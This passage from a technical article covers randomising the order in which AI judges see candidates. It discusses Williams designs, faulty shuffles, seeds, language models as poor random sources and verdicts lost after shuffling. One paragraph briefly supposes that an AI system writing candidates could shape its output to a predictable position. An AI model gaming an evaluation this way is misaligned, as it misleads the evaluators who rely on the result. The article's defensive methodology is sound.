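| Order 1 | A | B | D | C |
| Order 2 | B | C | A | D |
| Order 3 | C | D | B | A |
| Order 4 | D | A | C | B |

Every candidate appears once in each position. Each of the 12 possible neighbouring pairs, counting AB and BA separately, appears exactly once. Orders 1 and 3 are reversals of each other, as are orders 2 and 4, so each candidate comes before every other in half of the orders. This design needs no more orders than four rotations, and it also removes precedence cycles.

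Clinical trials in which patients receive several treatments in turn use the same ideas. *Multivariate Analysis of Data From Crossover Clinical Trials* calls a design "uniform within periods" if each treatment appears equally often in each period, and balanced for first-order carryover if each treatment directly precedes every other treatment equally often. Researchers also use Williams designs to order tasks for human raters. In *Middle ratings rise regardless of grammatical construction*, each participant rated 372 sentences in an order that balanced the transitions between sentence types.

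Yuan and Yuan tested several designs on AI judges choosing among four candidates, using 500 comparisons from the benchmark RewardBench 2. Four candidates have only 24 possible orders, so they could calculate each judge's average over all of them. They measured how far the average from four orders was from this full average. In the table, 100% is the expected squared error from using one random order, so lower figures are better. Four different orders chosen at random would leave 21.7% of that error.

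| Judge | Two random orders and their reversals | Four rotations | Williams design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 16.2% | 10.3% | 4.9% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 12.4% | 10.2% | 7.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.4% | 6.0% | 3.3% |
| Olmo-Hybrid-7B | 21.4% | 10.8% | 5.6% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 13.0% | 8.7% | 5.0% |

The Williams design was best for all five judges. Rotation was better than random pairs of reversed lists here, but not always on multiple-choice questions with more options. With six options, 13.5% of the error for Qwen3.8-27B remained with rotation, 12.0% with the reversed pairs, and 5.2% with the Williams design.

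The practical benefit can be much smaller. In *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, Li and Ding (2026) studied judges that accept or reject a series of items in one prompt, where each decision can influence the next. Under their statistical model, an item's expected score is the same with random shuffles as with a Williams design whose letters are randomly assigned to items, so the Williams design can help only by reducing random variation. In simulations with six items, it raised the chance of finding the best one by 1.2 to 3.1 percentage points for a judge modelled on Claude Haiku 4.5. It produced no detectable gain for a judge modelled on Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose decisions depended little on position.

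Balance also matters less when there are many orders. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026), AI judges picked a score from a list of possible scores. The experiment compared ten exactly balanced orders of that list with ten random ones. In 10 of 12 combinations of judge and dataset, there was no detectable difference in how well the averaged scores matched human ratings.

### When all orders are necessary

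The number of orders needed depends on what the evaluator assumes about the judge. Murphy and colleagues show that if the result depends only on the first k of n items, the average over all orders needs only n!/(n − k)! terms. For example, if a judge reads only the first two of ten answers, the average needs 10 × 9 = 90 terms, one for each ordered pair the judge could see.

An evaluator who assumes nothing about how order affects the judge can be certain of the right average only by using all n! orders. If a smaller set omits one order, and the judge behaves strangely only in that order, the average over the smaller set will miss the effect on the full average. No smaller set can rule this out, although a good design can make it unlikely to matter.

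Yuan and Yuan quantify this for a family of designs that includes rotations and Williams designs. With n candidates, averaging over a set of m orders leaves n!/m − 1 independent patterns of order effect unreduced. For six candidates and six orders, that is 119 patterns for both a rotation and a Williams design. The Williams design did better in their experiments because the patterns it left were weaker in the models they tested. A single uniform shuffle is unbiased however strong these patterns are, but its result can be far from the average over all orders.

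### Fair orders, neutral averages and correct verdicts

The Fisher-Yates shuffle is fair because every order is equally likely before the draw. The order it produces still puts one candidate first and another last, and the judge may respond to that.

A uniform order that is independent of the candidates makes the average neutral, meaning that each position counts equally for every candidate in the expected verdict. But the average can be neutral even if the judge ignores the candidates. Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, asked nine models to choose between two options in 18 dilemmas about values, and swapped the options in half of the runs. On one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 answered "B" in all 20 runs with the options in one order and all 20 with them swapped. Each option therefore won exactly 50% of the time, the same result as for a model that considered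 both and had no preference.

When DeepSeek-V4-Flash ran through a client that restricted its reasoning, it mostly gave the same letter in both orders on all 18 dilemmas. With reasoning enabled, it did so on only four. The failure to respond to the options was not visible in the balanced average and showed up only when Won and colleagues compared the two orders.

Li and Ding distinguish between measurement, which means recovering what a judge concluded, and validity, which means whether the judge applied the right criterion. Balanced orders help only with measurement. If a judge prefers longer answers wherever they appear, averaging the verdicts over every possible order will preserve that preference.

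Greater stability does not guarantee greater accuracy either. Ok and colleagues tested a method that combines a model's answers from one order and its reverse. It removed about a third of the cases in which a model's answer changed with the order, but partly by making the model give the same wrong answer every time. In Yuan and Yuan's tests on order-sensitive comparisons, replacing rotation with a Williams design lowered the share of Llama-3.1-8B's verdicts that depended on the starting list from 23.5% to 19.7%, but raised its accuracy by only 0.06 percentage points.

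## When the random source falls short

The Fisher-Yates shuffle makes every order equally likely only if a program implements it correctly and feeds it independent, uniform draws. Programs fail to meet both conditions. Some failures do no harm when there are only two candidates, while others undo the randomisation completely.

### The cost of an uneven coin

Suppose candidate X wins with probability p + β when it comes first and p − β when it comes second. Here p is the order-averaged preference, and β is half the gap between the two orders. Suppose also that the program puts X first with probability 1/2 + ε, so that a fair coin has ε = 0. X's expected win rate is then

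(1/2 + ε)(p + β) + (1/2 − ε)(p − β) = p + 2εβ

The error is 2εβ, which is zero if the coin is fair or the judge has no position bias. A coin that puts X first 85% of the time has ε = 0.85 − 0.5 = 0.35. With β = 0.10, X's win rate rises by 2 × 0.35 × 0.10 = 0.07, or 7 percentage points. If there are no ties, Y's win rate falls by the same amount, so the margin between them changes by 14 points.

The table gives X's gain in percentage points for several coins. The last column uses the judge from the earlier example, who picked X 80% of the time when it came first and 35% when it came second.

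| Chance that X comes first | β = 5 points | β = 10 points | β = 22.5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 51% | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.45 |
| 60% | 1 | 2 | 4.5 |
| 85% | 3.5 | 7 | 15.75 |
| 100% | 5 | 10 | 22.5 |

Collecting more verdicts does not reduce this error. With 10,000 comparisons, chance typically moves a win rate by half a point or less, so a false gain of 7 points would look like a very solid result. A 51% coin adds only 0.2 points at β = 10 points, and an evaluator would need roughly 60,000 comparisons before chance variation became that small.

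For a longer list of n candidates, let βₖ be the amount that position k adds to a candidate's chance of winning, and let 1/n + εₖ be the chance that the program puts the candidate there. The error, compared with a uniform shuffle, is ε₁β₁ + ε₂β₂ + … + εₙβₙ.

Both formulas assume that the uneven draw keeps favouring the same candidate. This happens easily because answer files tend to list the candidates in a fixed order, such as the new model's answer first and the baseline's second, and the coin only decides whether to swap them.

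### Swapping from the wrong range

A common mistake that looks almost identical to the correct shuffle is to swap each item in turn with one drawn from the entire list, instead of only from the items not yet placed. Kelly (2024), in *Zero Tolerance for Bias*, found this version in a well-known programming textbook with nine editions. The latest edition mentions the bias but leaves readers to look up an unbiased shuffle.

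With three items, the faulty program draws three times from three options, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 equally likely sequences of draws. These produce only six orders, and 27 is not divisible by 6, so some orders must be more likely than others.

| Final order, starting from A B C | Paths | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A B C | 4 | 14.8% |
| A C B | 5 | 18.5% |
| B A C | 5 | 18.5% |
| B C A | 5 | 18.5% |
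| C A B | 4 | 14.8% |
| C B A | 4 | 14.8% |

One faulty shuffle goes through the list and swaps the item at each position with one picked at random from the whole list. For three items that start in the order A, B, C, there are 27 equally likely sequences of swaps. B ends up first in 10 of them, A in 9 and C in 8. With two items, the four possible sequences produce each order twice, so the mistake has no effect on pairs. For every longer list, the shuffle is uneven because the number of sequences, nⁿ, is not divisible by the number of orders, n!.

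The unevenness grows modestly with the length of the list. With ten candidates, the one listed second in the file comes first 12.9% of the time and the one listed last 7.7%, instead of 10% each. The effect on verdicts is smaller. Seo's small image judge had an extreme position bias, choosing the first of four pictures 52.5% of the time. If it chose the other three positions about equally often, and four equally good pictures went through the faulty shuffle, the picture the shuffle helped most would win about 26.6% of the time and the one it hurt most about 23.6%, compared with 25% each under a fair shuffle.

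Drawing from too small a range does far more damage. An off-by-one error in the shuffle can prevent items from swapping with themselves, so no item ever stays in its original position. Three candidates filed as A B C can then appear only as B C A or C A B. Two candidates always appear in the reverse of their file order. In the formula, ε is then 1/2 or −1/2, and the error is the full β.

### Sorting with a random comparison

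Most programming languages have a built-in sorting function that accepts a rule for comparing two items. Sorting methods rely on that rule giving consistent answers. If A comes before B and B before C, the program may place A before C without comparing them. A rule that answers at random is a tempting shortcut for shuffling a list, but it doesn't meet this requirement.

Insertion sort, one of the simplest methods, shows how the shortcut goes wrong. It moves each item in turn towards the front for as long as the rule puts that item before its neighbour. With a random rule, the last item has a 50% chance of losing its first comparison and staying last, however long the list is. In a fair shuffle of ten items, it would stay last 10% of the time. Other sorting methods distort the order in other ways, but no method that makes a limited number of comparisons can shuffle three or more items exactly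 uniformly, because no fixed number of fair coin flips gives a probability of one third.

Microsoft made this mistake publicly in 2010. To settle an antitrust case, it had agreed to offer European Windows users a choice of browsers, with the five leading ones "displayed in random order each time the Choice Screen is presented", according to the agreement as reported by IT World Canada. Rivals had objected to an earlier plan to list the browsers alphabetically by maker, because Apple's Safari would always have come first.

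The Slovak technology site DSL.sk noticed that the order on the ballot page did not look random. Rob Weir (2010), in *Doing the Microsoft Shuffle*, then copied the page's code and ran it 10,000 times in each of two browsers. Every figure in this table should have been close to 20%.

| Browser on the ballot | First, run in Internet Explorer | Last, run in Internet Explorer | First, run in Firefox | Last, run in Firefox |
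|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet Explorer | 13.0% | 50.3% | 24.9% | 5.9% |
| Firefox | 21.0% | 12.5% | 24.9% | 6.2% |
| Opera | 21.3% | 25.4% | 16.1% | 12.0% |
| Chrome | 26.0% | 5.7% | 9.5% | 22.7% |
| Safari | 18.7% | 6.1% | 24.6% | 53.2% |

The same code gave very different results in the two browsers, as one would expect if they sorted lists differently. A developer who tested such a shuffle on one machine would learn little about how it behaves on another.

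Some people suspected Microsoft of rigging the ballot. In *Expert questions randomness of browser ballot*, Collins reports a theory that the company knew users were more likely to click on the right-hand side of the screen, where Internet Explorer kept appearing. iTnews' *Microsoft amends code for browser ballot screen* reports the opposite complaint, that Internet Explorer came first too often. That was true when the code ran in Firefox. But according to The Register's *Microsoft rejiggers EU browser ballot after complaints* (2010), the ballot appeared on machines where Internet Explorer was the default browser, and on those machines Internet Explorer came first less often than any of the other four browsers. Weir thought the flaw was a beginner's error, and Microsoft changed the algorithm within about a week of his post.

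The random numbers themselves were fine. When Weir replaced the random sort with a Fisher-Yates shuffle using the browser's ordinary generator, each browser appeared in each position 19.1% to 20.9% of the time. Differences of that size are normal in 10,000 runs (p = 0.15).

In a judging experiment, a candidate treated like Internet Explorer would be shown last 30 percentage points too often. If being shown last raised its chance of winning by 10 points compared with the other positions, its overall chance would rise by about 3 points. Pairs are usually safe because sorting two items takes only one comparison, and a random answer to it is a fair coin flip.

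A sound way to shuffle by sorting is to give each candidate one random number and sort by those numbers. Each number stays the same throughout the sort, so the comparisons are consistent. Weir uses this method in spreadsheets. Its only weakness is that two candidates can receive the same number, which is very unlikely in a short list.

### Remainders and weak low bits

A random number generator typically produces whole numbers from a large fixed range, such as 0 to 4,294,967,295, while a shuffle needs numbers from small ranges. Many programs convert the large number to a small one by dividing it by the size of the small range and keeping the remainder, an operation called modulo. If the size of the small range does not divide the size of the large one evenly, some remainders turn up more often than others.

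If someone chooses among four candidates by rolling a die and subtracting 4 from any 5 or 6, candidates 1 and 2 each have a one-third chance of being chosen, while candidates 3 and 4 each have only one sixth. Kelly recommends rejection instead, ignoring any 5 or 6 and rolling again.

With a modern generator and a short list, this bias is far too small to matter. A 32-bit generator has 4,294,967,296 possible values. In a draw from ten, the favoured remainders occur 429,496,730 times each and the others 429,496,729 times. Even an old generator with only 32,768 values favours some remainders by 0.03%. The difference reaches 4% only with a range as small as a single random byte, which has 256 values, and even then the probabilities are 10.2% and 9.8% instead of 10%. A draw between two candidates has no modulo bias, because each of these ranges contains an even number of values.

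For pairs, the order depends on the remainder after dividing by 2, which is set by the number's last binary digit. In many older generators, that digit was hardly random. A common type multiplies the previous number by a constant, adds another constant and keeps a fixed number of binary digits. If both constants are odd, the results alternate between odd and even. Kelly notes that on some commercial Unix systems, repeated coin flips made this way alternated between 0 and 1 for ever.

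A coin that alternates between heads and tails passes any test that only counts outcomes, since exactly half its flips are heads. The harm depends on how the tasks are arranged. If a file alternates between easy and hard questions, X could come first on every easy question and second on every hard one. If the position bias β is 5 points on the easy questions and 20 on the hard ones, where the answers seem closer in quality, X gains 5 points on half the file and loses 20 on the other half. Its overall win rate is then 7.5 points too low, even though it came first exactly half the time.

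### Seeds that are too small

A pseudorandom generator calculates all its output from its seed, so it cannot produce more different results than there are seeds. A 32-bit seed has about 4.3 billion values, which is more than the 479 million possible orders of 12 candidates but fewer than the 6.2 billion orders of 13.

| Size of seed | Longest list for which there are enough seeds to reach every order |
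|---|---|
| 16 bits | 8 |
| 32 bits | 12 |
| 64 bits | 20 |
| 128 bits | 34 |

The size of the seed is easy to confuse with the generator's period, which is how many numbers it produces before repeating. Kelly criticises the official Java documentation for recommending a long period to fix the problem of missing orders. Some versions of the Mersenne Twister, a widely used generator, have a very long period but can be seeded with only 64 bits. The first shuffle after seeding therefore has at most 2⁶⁴ possible results, fewer than the number of ways to order 21 items.

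Even a 128-bit seed can produce only one in 10²⁹ of the possible orders of a 52-card deck. But judges rarely see more than ten candidates, and a 32-bit seed has, on average, 1,184 possible values for each of the 3.6 million orders of ten.

The seeds will not divide evenly among the orders. If the generator assigns seeds to orders about as irregularly as chance would, a typical order's probability will be about 3% above or below an equal share. These differences largely cancel across the 362,880 orders that put a given candidate first, so that candidate's chance of coming first would differ from 10% by around 0.0005 percentage points. Even a 16-bit seed, which can reach fewer than 2% of the orders of ten candidates, would typically leave each candidate's chance of coming first within a few tenths of a percentage point of 10%. A seed can therefore be far too small to produce every order and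 still balance the positions well enough for judging.

Kelly adds that a series of shuffles needs more randomness than a single one. A benchmark with 1,000 pairs has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible combinations of orders, and a generator seeded once with 32 bits can reach only 4.3 billion of them. This limit does not change the expected win rate if each pair is equally likely to appear in either order. If the orders of any two pairs are also independent, it does not change how much the win rate varies by chance.

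### Seeds reset before every item

Researchers often fix the seed so that others can repeat their work exactly. This is good practice if the program sets the seed once, at the start of the run. If it sets the same seed again before each item, the generator starts over and shuffles every list of the same length the same way, so it swaps either every pair or none.

For judging, this is as bad as not shuffling. If the new model's answer always comes first in the file, it will also be shown in the same position every time, and its win rate will be wrong by the full β, in a direction that depends on the seed. Even if the researcher chose the seed at random, so that each position was equally likely beforehand, a single random draw would determine the position for the whole experiment.

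The mistake can also come from software that the researcher never sees. Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, let Google's Gemini models write and run Python code to draw random numbers. The models wrote a suitable command and did not set a seed, yet separate runs kept returning the same results. The environment that ran the code probably started with the same seed each time and carried nothing over between runs.

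Results improved when the researchers told the models to seed the generator, for example from the current time. Gemini 3.0 Pro did this reliably, but Gemini 2.5 sometimes left the seeding out of its code. But when seeds come from the clock, runs that start at almost the same moment can get related or identical ones. Gu and colleagues saw certain numbers come up too often when many draws happened at once. Evaluators often send thousands of comparisons in parallel, so it is safer to draw all the orders in one program before sending any comparisons.

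An evaluator can check for this fault with a few lines of code that count how often each candidate appeared in each position. The evaluator also looks at the orders in sequence, because a coin that alternates between heads and tails gives equal counts even though it is predictable.

### Language models as random sources

A developer might ask an AI judge to shuffle the answers or flip a coin. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o to make several kinds of random choice, with 200 separate requests for each kind.

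| Request | Most common answer | Share of answers | Fair share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A coin flip | Heads | 85% | 50% |
| A number from 1 to 10 | 7 | 97% | 10% |
| A number from 1 to 100 | 42 | 78% | 1% |
| A letter of the alphabet | G | 47% | 4% |

The coin in the first row lands heads 85% of the time. If heads always means that X goes first, and going first raises X's chance of winning by 10 points while going second lowers it by 10, the formula gives X an average gain of 7 points. In a Fisher-Yates shuffle of ten candidates, a model that answers 7 to the first draw puts the seventh candidate last, which would happen 97% of the time.

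A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and ordinary software then uses a normal random number generator to draw one according to those probabilities. The unevenness comes from the probabilities, which the model has learned from text and from later training.

Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, confirmed this by calculating the probabilities directly instead of counting answers. In all 15 pairs of models, the version trained to follow instructions was less uniform than the version before that training. For numbers from 1 to 10, the most likely answer was 7 in 28 of 33 tests of instruction-trained models, and for numbers from 1 to 5 it was 3 in 30 of 33. These models also almost never chose the lowest or highest number. In a shuffle, the last candidate in the file stays last only if the highest number is drawn, so with these models' draws it would almost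 never stay there.

Changing the prompt did not help much. Jang and colleagues tried pointing out the bias, giving examples and asking the model to follow a sampling procedure step by step. On average, at least 43% of the probability was still on the wrong answers. When they asked the model to describe the desired probabilities, the figure fell to 3%. The model could correctly describe the odds of a coin flip but could not produce flips that matched them. When they told it not to pick the number 42, it picked 37 in 52% of its answers.

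Asking a model for a complete shuffle is no safer. In *UnpredictaBench*, Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues (2026) gave models lists of up to five items and asked for 100 independent shuffles of each. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed on every list. The best models passed on about 37% of the lists, and Python's ordinary random generator passed on all of them. The test was lenient. It rejected a model only when the mismatch was extreme, and it checked only which item came first, so a model could pass while arranging the remaining items in a fixed pattern. The models ran with reasoning switched off.

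Choosing where to put the correct answer in a multiple-choice question is similar to choosing the order in which a judge sees candidates. In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, Zhao, Du and Wang (2026) told six models to write 1,000 medical questions each and to spread the correct answers evenly over A, B, C and D. GPT-OSS-120B put 54.6% of the correct answers at C and 4.5% at A. GPT-4o put 46.8% at B and 5.5% at D.

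A model's random choices can themselves have a position bias. When Gu and colleagues asked for a random pick from "left, right, up, down, fire", the most common pick was "up". When they moved "up" and "down" to the front of the list, the most common picks became "left" and "right". A developer who asks a model to choose the order may therefore introduce the bias that the random order was meant to remove.

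The content of the options can also skew a model's random choices. Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, studied forced choices between social groups, presenting each pair in both orders. Even when models' responses described the choices as random, or the prompt told them to choose at random, the choices were far from even. If a model sees two answers before choosing which goes first, its choice may depend on what they say.

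Results vary with the task. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) found that several models gave nearly fair coin flips in one language and almost always the same answer in another. Most models in that study produced four-digit PINs with nearly uniform digits. Even so, a developer would have to test each model with the exact prompt and language in use, and repeat the test after every update.

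Requesting many random values in one response makes the totals more even, but the values are no longer independent. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) asked versions of Llama 3.1 for sequences of ten numbers from 0 to 10. A random sequence of that length most often contains three repeats, whereas the instruction-trained models most often produced none. A model that avoided repeats in the same way would switch the order of pairs too regularly, like the alternating coin.

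A biased coin can give fair results if its flips are independent. Kelly describes a method from the mathematician John von Neumann in which you flip twice, start again if both flips match, and otherwise use the second flip. Heads-tails and tails-heads are equally likely whatever the coin's bias, so the result is fair. With GPT-4o's 85% coin, each fair flip would take nearly eight separate requests on average. All the randomness would still come from the generator that picks the model's words. A program can call such a generator directly, with very little computation, and should do so before it builds the judge's prompt.

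### Whether true randomness is necessary

Kelly goes further and argues that pseudorandom generators are unsuitable for unbiased shuffling. On this view, every order must remain possible, and equally likely, until a physically random source determines the order. Many processors now contain such a source, based on thermal noise, and can deliver tens of millions of random bits per second. Kelly's shuffling program needs at most 64 bits per item on average, so the time this takes is negligible.

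Kelly is right that a generator with a fixed number of seeds cannot make six orders exactly equally likely, because 6 does not divide any power of 2. The practical case is much weaker for short lists, because the errors from a 32-bit seed are thousands of times smaller than anything an evaluator could detect in the verdicts. In Ansari's check of number choices, both a seeded generator from the Python library NumPy and a cryptographic generator came within 1% of uniform over 200,000 draws, with no more deviation than chance would produce. That test measured only how often each number appeared, so it could not have detected an alternating sequence, but modern generators do not have that weakness.

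Physical sources can fail as well. Because of poor mixing, the 1969 US draft lottery selected too many men with December birthdays. Kelly also mentions three commercial hardware generators that failed statistical tests in the 1990s, and a more recent AMD processor instruction for random numbers that was badly broken. Combining several independent sources reduces the risk.

A well-seeded modern generator is enough for shuffling two to ten candidates, provided that the program shuffles correctly and does not keep resetting the seed. Other researchers can recreate the orders from the recorded seed, whereas an evaluator who uses a hardware source has to save every order. Physical randomness is more valuable when someone could gain by predicting the orders. Kelly notes that weaknesses such as small or guessable seeds have allowed successful attacks on commercial poker software.

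## Keeping the order independent of the candidates

A program can draw every order with equal probability and still produce a biased result. The average verdict is neutral only if the order is also independent of the candidates and of which verdicts the evaluator keeps.

Without a shuffle, the order can easily depend on the candidates. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) explain in *JudgeSense* that they withdrew an early version of their benchmark for AI judges partly because it put the correct candidate first in every pair, so a judge that always answered "A" would have been marked right every time. In Seo's image study, sorting the pictures by identifier usually put the same image generator first, so a preference for the first position could be mistaken for one for that generator. Rotating the lists separated the two effects. Over all three orders, the small judge still chose pictures from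 the generator with the highest human ratings 57.9% of the time, against 27.2% by chance, so it was responding to content as well as position.

A good shuffle breaks any link between the order and the candidates that exists when the program makes the draw. But a link can also form because someone predicted the order, or because of what happens to the verdicts afterwards.

### Neutral and unpredictable orders

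A random order can be neutral even if it is public. Suppose an evaluator takes the orders for 1,000 comparisons from a public list of coin flips. If the two models wrote their answers without regard to the list, and the evaluator counts every verdict, the order still favours neither model on average, because nobody has used the list to shape the answers or select the verdicts.

The order should be unpredictable when a researcher who favours one candidate is still choosing the questions. Suppose X wins 60% of the time when it comes first and 40% when it comes second, so it wins 50% overall if the two orders are equally common. A researcher who favours X and can predict the order could skip questions where X would come second. If the researcher skips half of those questions, X comes first in two thirds of the remaining comparisons and wins 53.3% of them.

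Counting how often each candidate comes first would expose that, but it would not expose a researcher who saves the questions where position matters most for the turns when X comes first. That researcher would be deliberately creating the kind of error that an alternating coin can cause by accident.

The same concern applies to an AI system that writes or selects candidates. If the system could predict where its candidate would appear, its output might depend on that position. The orders would still be uniformly random, but the judge would see different candidates in different orders, so the average would no longer compare two fixed answers. An evaluator can prevent this without knowing whether a given model would do it.

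Some tools make the order predictable on purpose. Arize's *Pairwise Evaluator* describes a tool that derives the order from the two texts, so that a rerun shows each pair in the same order. Arize, which sells software for monitoring AI systems, notes that the method only has to balance the orders across a dataset. This is reasonable for a developer testing a new prompt privately, but it is a poor choice for a contest because the order can be worked out before the judge sees anything.

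The order is unpredictable only if the seed is secret and the evaluator draws the order after the candidates are final. If the seed is public or small enough to guess, the people choosing the candidates can work out every order in advance, however late the draw. Even with a secret seed, they can learn the orders if the program saves them early in a file they can read. The evaluator can publish the seed once all the verdicts are in, so that others can recreate the orders, but then needs a new seed for the next evaluation.

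### Evidence from clinical trials

Medical researchers have measured the effects of foreseeable assignments in clinical trials, where a doctor who knows that the next patient will get the new drug may enrol a healthier patient, or wait. The EQUATOR Network's *17a. Sequence Generation*, part of the CONSORT 2025 guideline on reporting trials, therefore separates generating a random sequence from concealing it. Randomness stops staff from working out the next assignment from earlier ones, and concealment, for example in numbered opaque envelopes, stops them from looking it up. Alternating between treatments makes the next assignment predictable, and the guideline objects to calling it even "quasi-random".

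Ideally, the people who make the allocation schedule have no part in enrolling patients. Where that is not possible, the EQUATOR Network's *19. Implementation* recommends that the schedule be "locked away from even the person who generated it".

In 1995, Kenneth Schulz and colleagues compared 250 trials from 33 meta-analyses on pregnancy and childbirth. Trials with inadequate concealment exaggerated the treatment's benefit by 41%, and trials with unclear concealment by 30%. These percentages refer to odds ratios, which are the odds of an outcome with the treatment divided by the odds without it. A 41% exaggeration would change a useless treatment's odds ratio from 1 to 0.59, so the treatment would appear to cut the odds of a bad outcome by 41%.

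Newer estimates are much smaller. In *Compelling evidence from meta-epidemiological studies demonstrates overestimation of effects in randomized trials*, Wang, Parpia and colleagues (2024), including Schulz, combined 41 studies of how trial methods affect results. Inadequate concealment multiplied the odds ratio by 0.92 (95% interval 0.88 to 0.97), an exaggeration of about 8%, and badly generated sequences multiplied it by 0.94. They call these overestimates modest and rate their certainty as moderate.

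The effect also varies by field and by type of outcome. *Empirical evidence of study design biases in nutrition randomised controlled trials* found no exaggeration on average across 46 meta-analyses (ratio 1.00, interval 0.96 to 1.04). *Trial-level characteristics associate with treatment effect estimates*, a review of 80 such studies, found that 11 of 18 analyses of yes-or-no outcomes linked poor or unclear concealment to larger effects, as did 5 of 6 analyses of subjective outcomes. A judge's preference is highly subjective, which makes the parallel somewhat more worrying.

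Still, the parallel is weak. In a medical trial, staff who can foresee the next assignment can give one treatment the healthier patients, and the error can then be as large as the differences between patients. A comparison of AI outputs always includes both candidates, so if the candidates and questions are final and the judge's bias is constant, even complete control of the order can add no more than β to a candidate's win rate. Software can also draw the order and send the prompt without human involvement. The medical figures come from comparing careful trials with careless ones, which may differ in other ways too. They are good evidence that people act on assignments they can foresee, but the 8% can't be applied to win rates.

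### Verdicts that disappear after the shuffle

Some judgments produce no usable verdict because the judge refuses, times out, reaches its length limit, or writes something from which the program cannot extract one. Dropping these cases can leave a set of judgments in which the order is no longer independent of the candidates.

Suppose X is a long answer and Y a short one. The judge from the earlier example picks X 80% of the time when X comes first and 35% when it comes second, which averages to 57.5% across the two orders. Suppose also that the judge fails to give a verdict in 4% of cases when X comes first and 36% when X comes second, and that these failures are unrelated to which answer would have won.

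| | X shown first | X shown second | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons drawn | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Failures | 20 | 180 | 200 |
| Verdicts kept | 480 | 320 | 800 |
| Wins for X | 384 | 112 | 496 |
| X's win rate among kept verdicts | 80% | 35% | 62% |

Although the shuffle was fair, X's win rate comes out 4.5 points too high, the same as if the program had used a coin that puts X first 60% of the time.

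In *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026) found that Claude Haiku 4.5 gave invalid output in 81.74% of calls on questions from JudgeBench, where more than half of its calls hit the length limit, but in only 0.94% on LLMBar, a set of short instruction-following comparisons. These rates don't show that failures depend on the order, but *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) contains a small case where they apparently did. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 80 questions ten times in each order. In one order, the program could not read any of the ten verdicts on one question, so the researchers excluded that question from that order's results. They kept all 80 questions in the reversed order. Excluding one question in 80 can move a win rate by only about a percentage point.

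How an evaluator counts invalid verdicts can affect the result more than the bias under study. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) showed pairs to various judges in both orders. GPT-OSS 120B changed its verdict on 6.1% of the RewardBench pairs for which both verdicts were valid. Counting every pair with an invalid verdict as a change raises that to 10.1%. Qwen3.6 27B gave valid verdicts in both orders on only 263 of 350 JudgeBench pairs. It changed its verdict on 8.0% of those, but counting the other pairs as changes would raise the rate to about 31%.

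The first remedy is to log every draw before sending the prompt, so that draws that end in failure are recorded too. In the example, the log would contain 500 comparisons in each order but only 480 and 320 usable verdicts. The evaluator could then calculate X's win rate separately for each order and average the two, which gives the correct rate of (80% + 35%) / 2 = 57.5%. This works only because the failures had nothing to do with who would have won. If the judge mostly failed on questions that X would have lost, both win rates would be too high. A more cautious evaluator would report that X won 49.6% of all comparisons, Y won 30.4% and 20% failed, so X's true rate must lie between 49.6% and 69.6%.

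The program can instead retry a failed comparison, but it must keep the original order. If it shuffles again after each failure, X will come first in 60% of the comparisons that eventually succeed, and the figure will again be 62%. A new shuffle is safe only if the failure could not have depended on the order, as with a network outage. Seo allowed one retry with identical inputs after a software error, but none for an invalid answer. Feng and colleagues also retried only when the system returned no answer, and kept invalid answers as a separate category. They point out that keeping only the valid answers changes what the experiment measures.

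Otherwise the evaluator can count failures by a rule chosen before seeing any results. Li and colleagues count an invalid verdict as an error. Arize's tool gives it the same score as a tie but labels it separately. Counting each failure in the example as half a win for each side gives X 59.6%, which still differs from 57.5%. With a fixed rule, nobody can pick the one that suits a favoured candidate, and other people can recalculate the result under a different rule.

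Forcing the judge to answer is a bad way to avoid failures. Software can restrict a model's first word to the permitted verdicts, so that every call returns one. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, tested this on 924 pairs where small Qwen3 judges would not have begun with a verdict in both orders. The forced verdict changed with the order on 829 of them (89.7%), and in all but two of those cases the judge chose whichever response came first. When the judges could reason in writing before answering, the verdict changed with the order 47.5% of the time. If every failure in the example became a win for the first answer, X's win rate would drop to 51.6%, a larger error than dropping the failures would cause.

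Dropping ties carries the same risk if ties are more common in one order. Even with balanced orders, how ties are handled can affect the conclusions. Feng and colleagues combined four votes per question from Qwen3.6, two in each order, and found that making its answers less random produced more ties. Settling ties with a coin flip instead of treating them as abstentions changed the estimated effect on accuracy by 9.84 percentage points.

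Evaluators who judge every pair in both orders sometimes keep only the pairs where the same candidate wins both times. Positions stay balanced because each remaining pair contributes one verdict from each order, but the set of pairs changes. *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (2026), a study of AI judges for image editing, observes that this rule "filters rather than resolves" the instability of verdicts. Swapping the order reversed 60.9% of verdicts from its judge qwen3.5, so the rule would remove most of that judge's data.

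Clinical trials give little guidance on the size of the problem. Schulz and colleagues did not find larger effects in trials that excluded participants after randomisation, but suspected that many reports did not mention exclusions. Wang and colleagues found, with low certainty, that missing outcome data may lead trials to underestimate effects.

### Clues to the original order

Shuffling changes where the judge sees a candidate, but the text may still reveal where it came from. Suppose a user asks a model to try again, and the second attempt begins by promising more detail than "the previous response". If the judge sees this attempt second, it seems to criticise the answer above it. When it appears first, the judge has not seen any previous response, and may take the reference for a mistake or infer that this is the revised version.

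If the judge assumes that revisions are better, the second attempt benefits in either position. The original order has then led to a content bias, a preference for a feature of the candidate itself, which shuffling doesn't remove.

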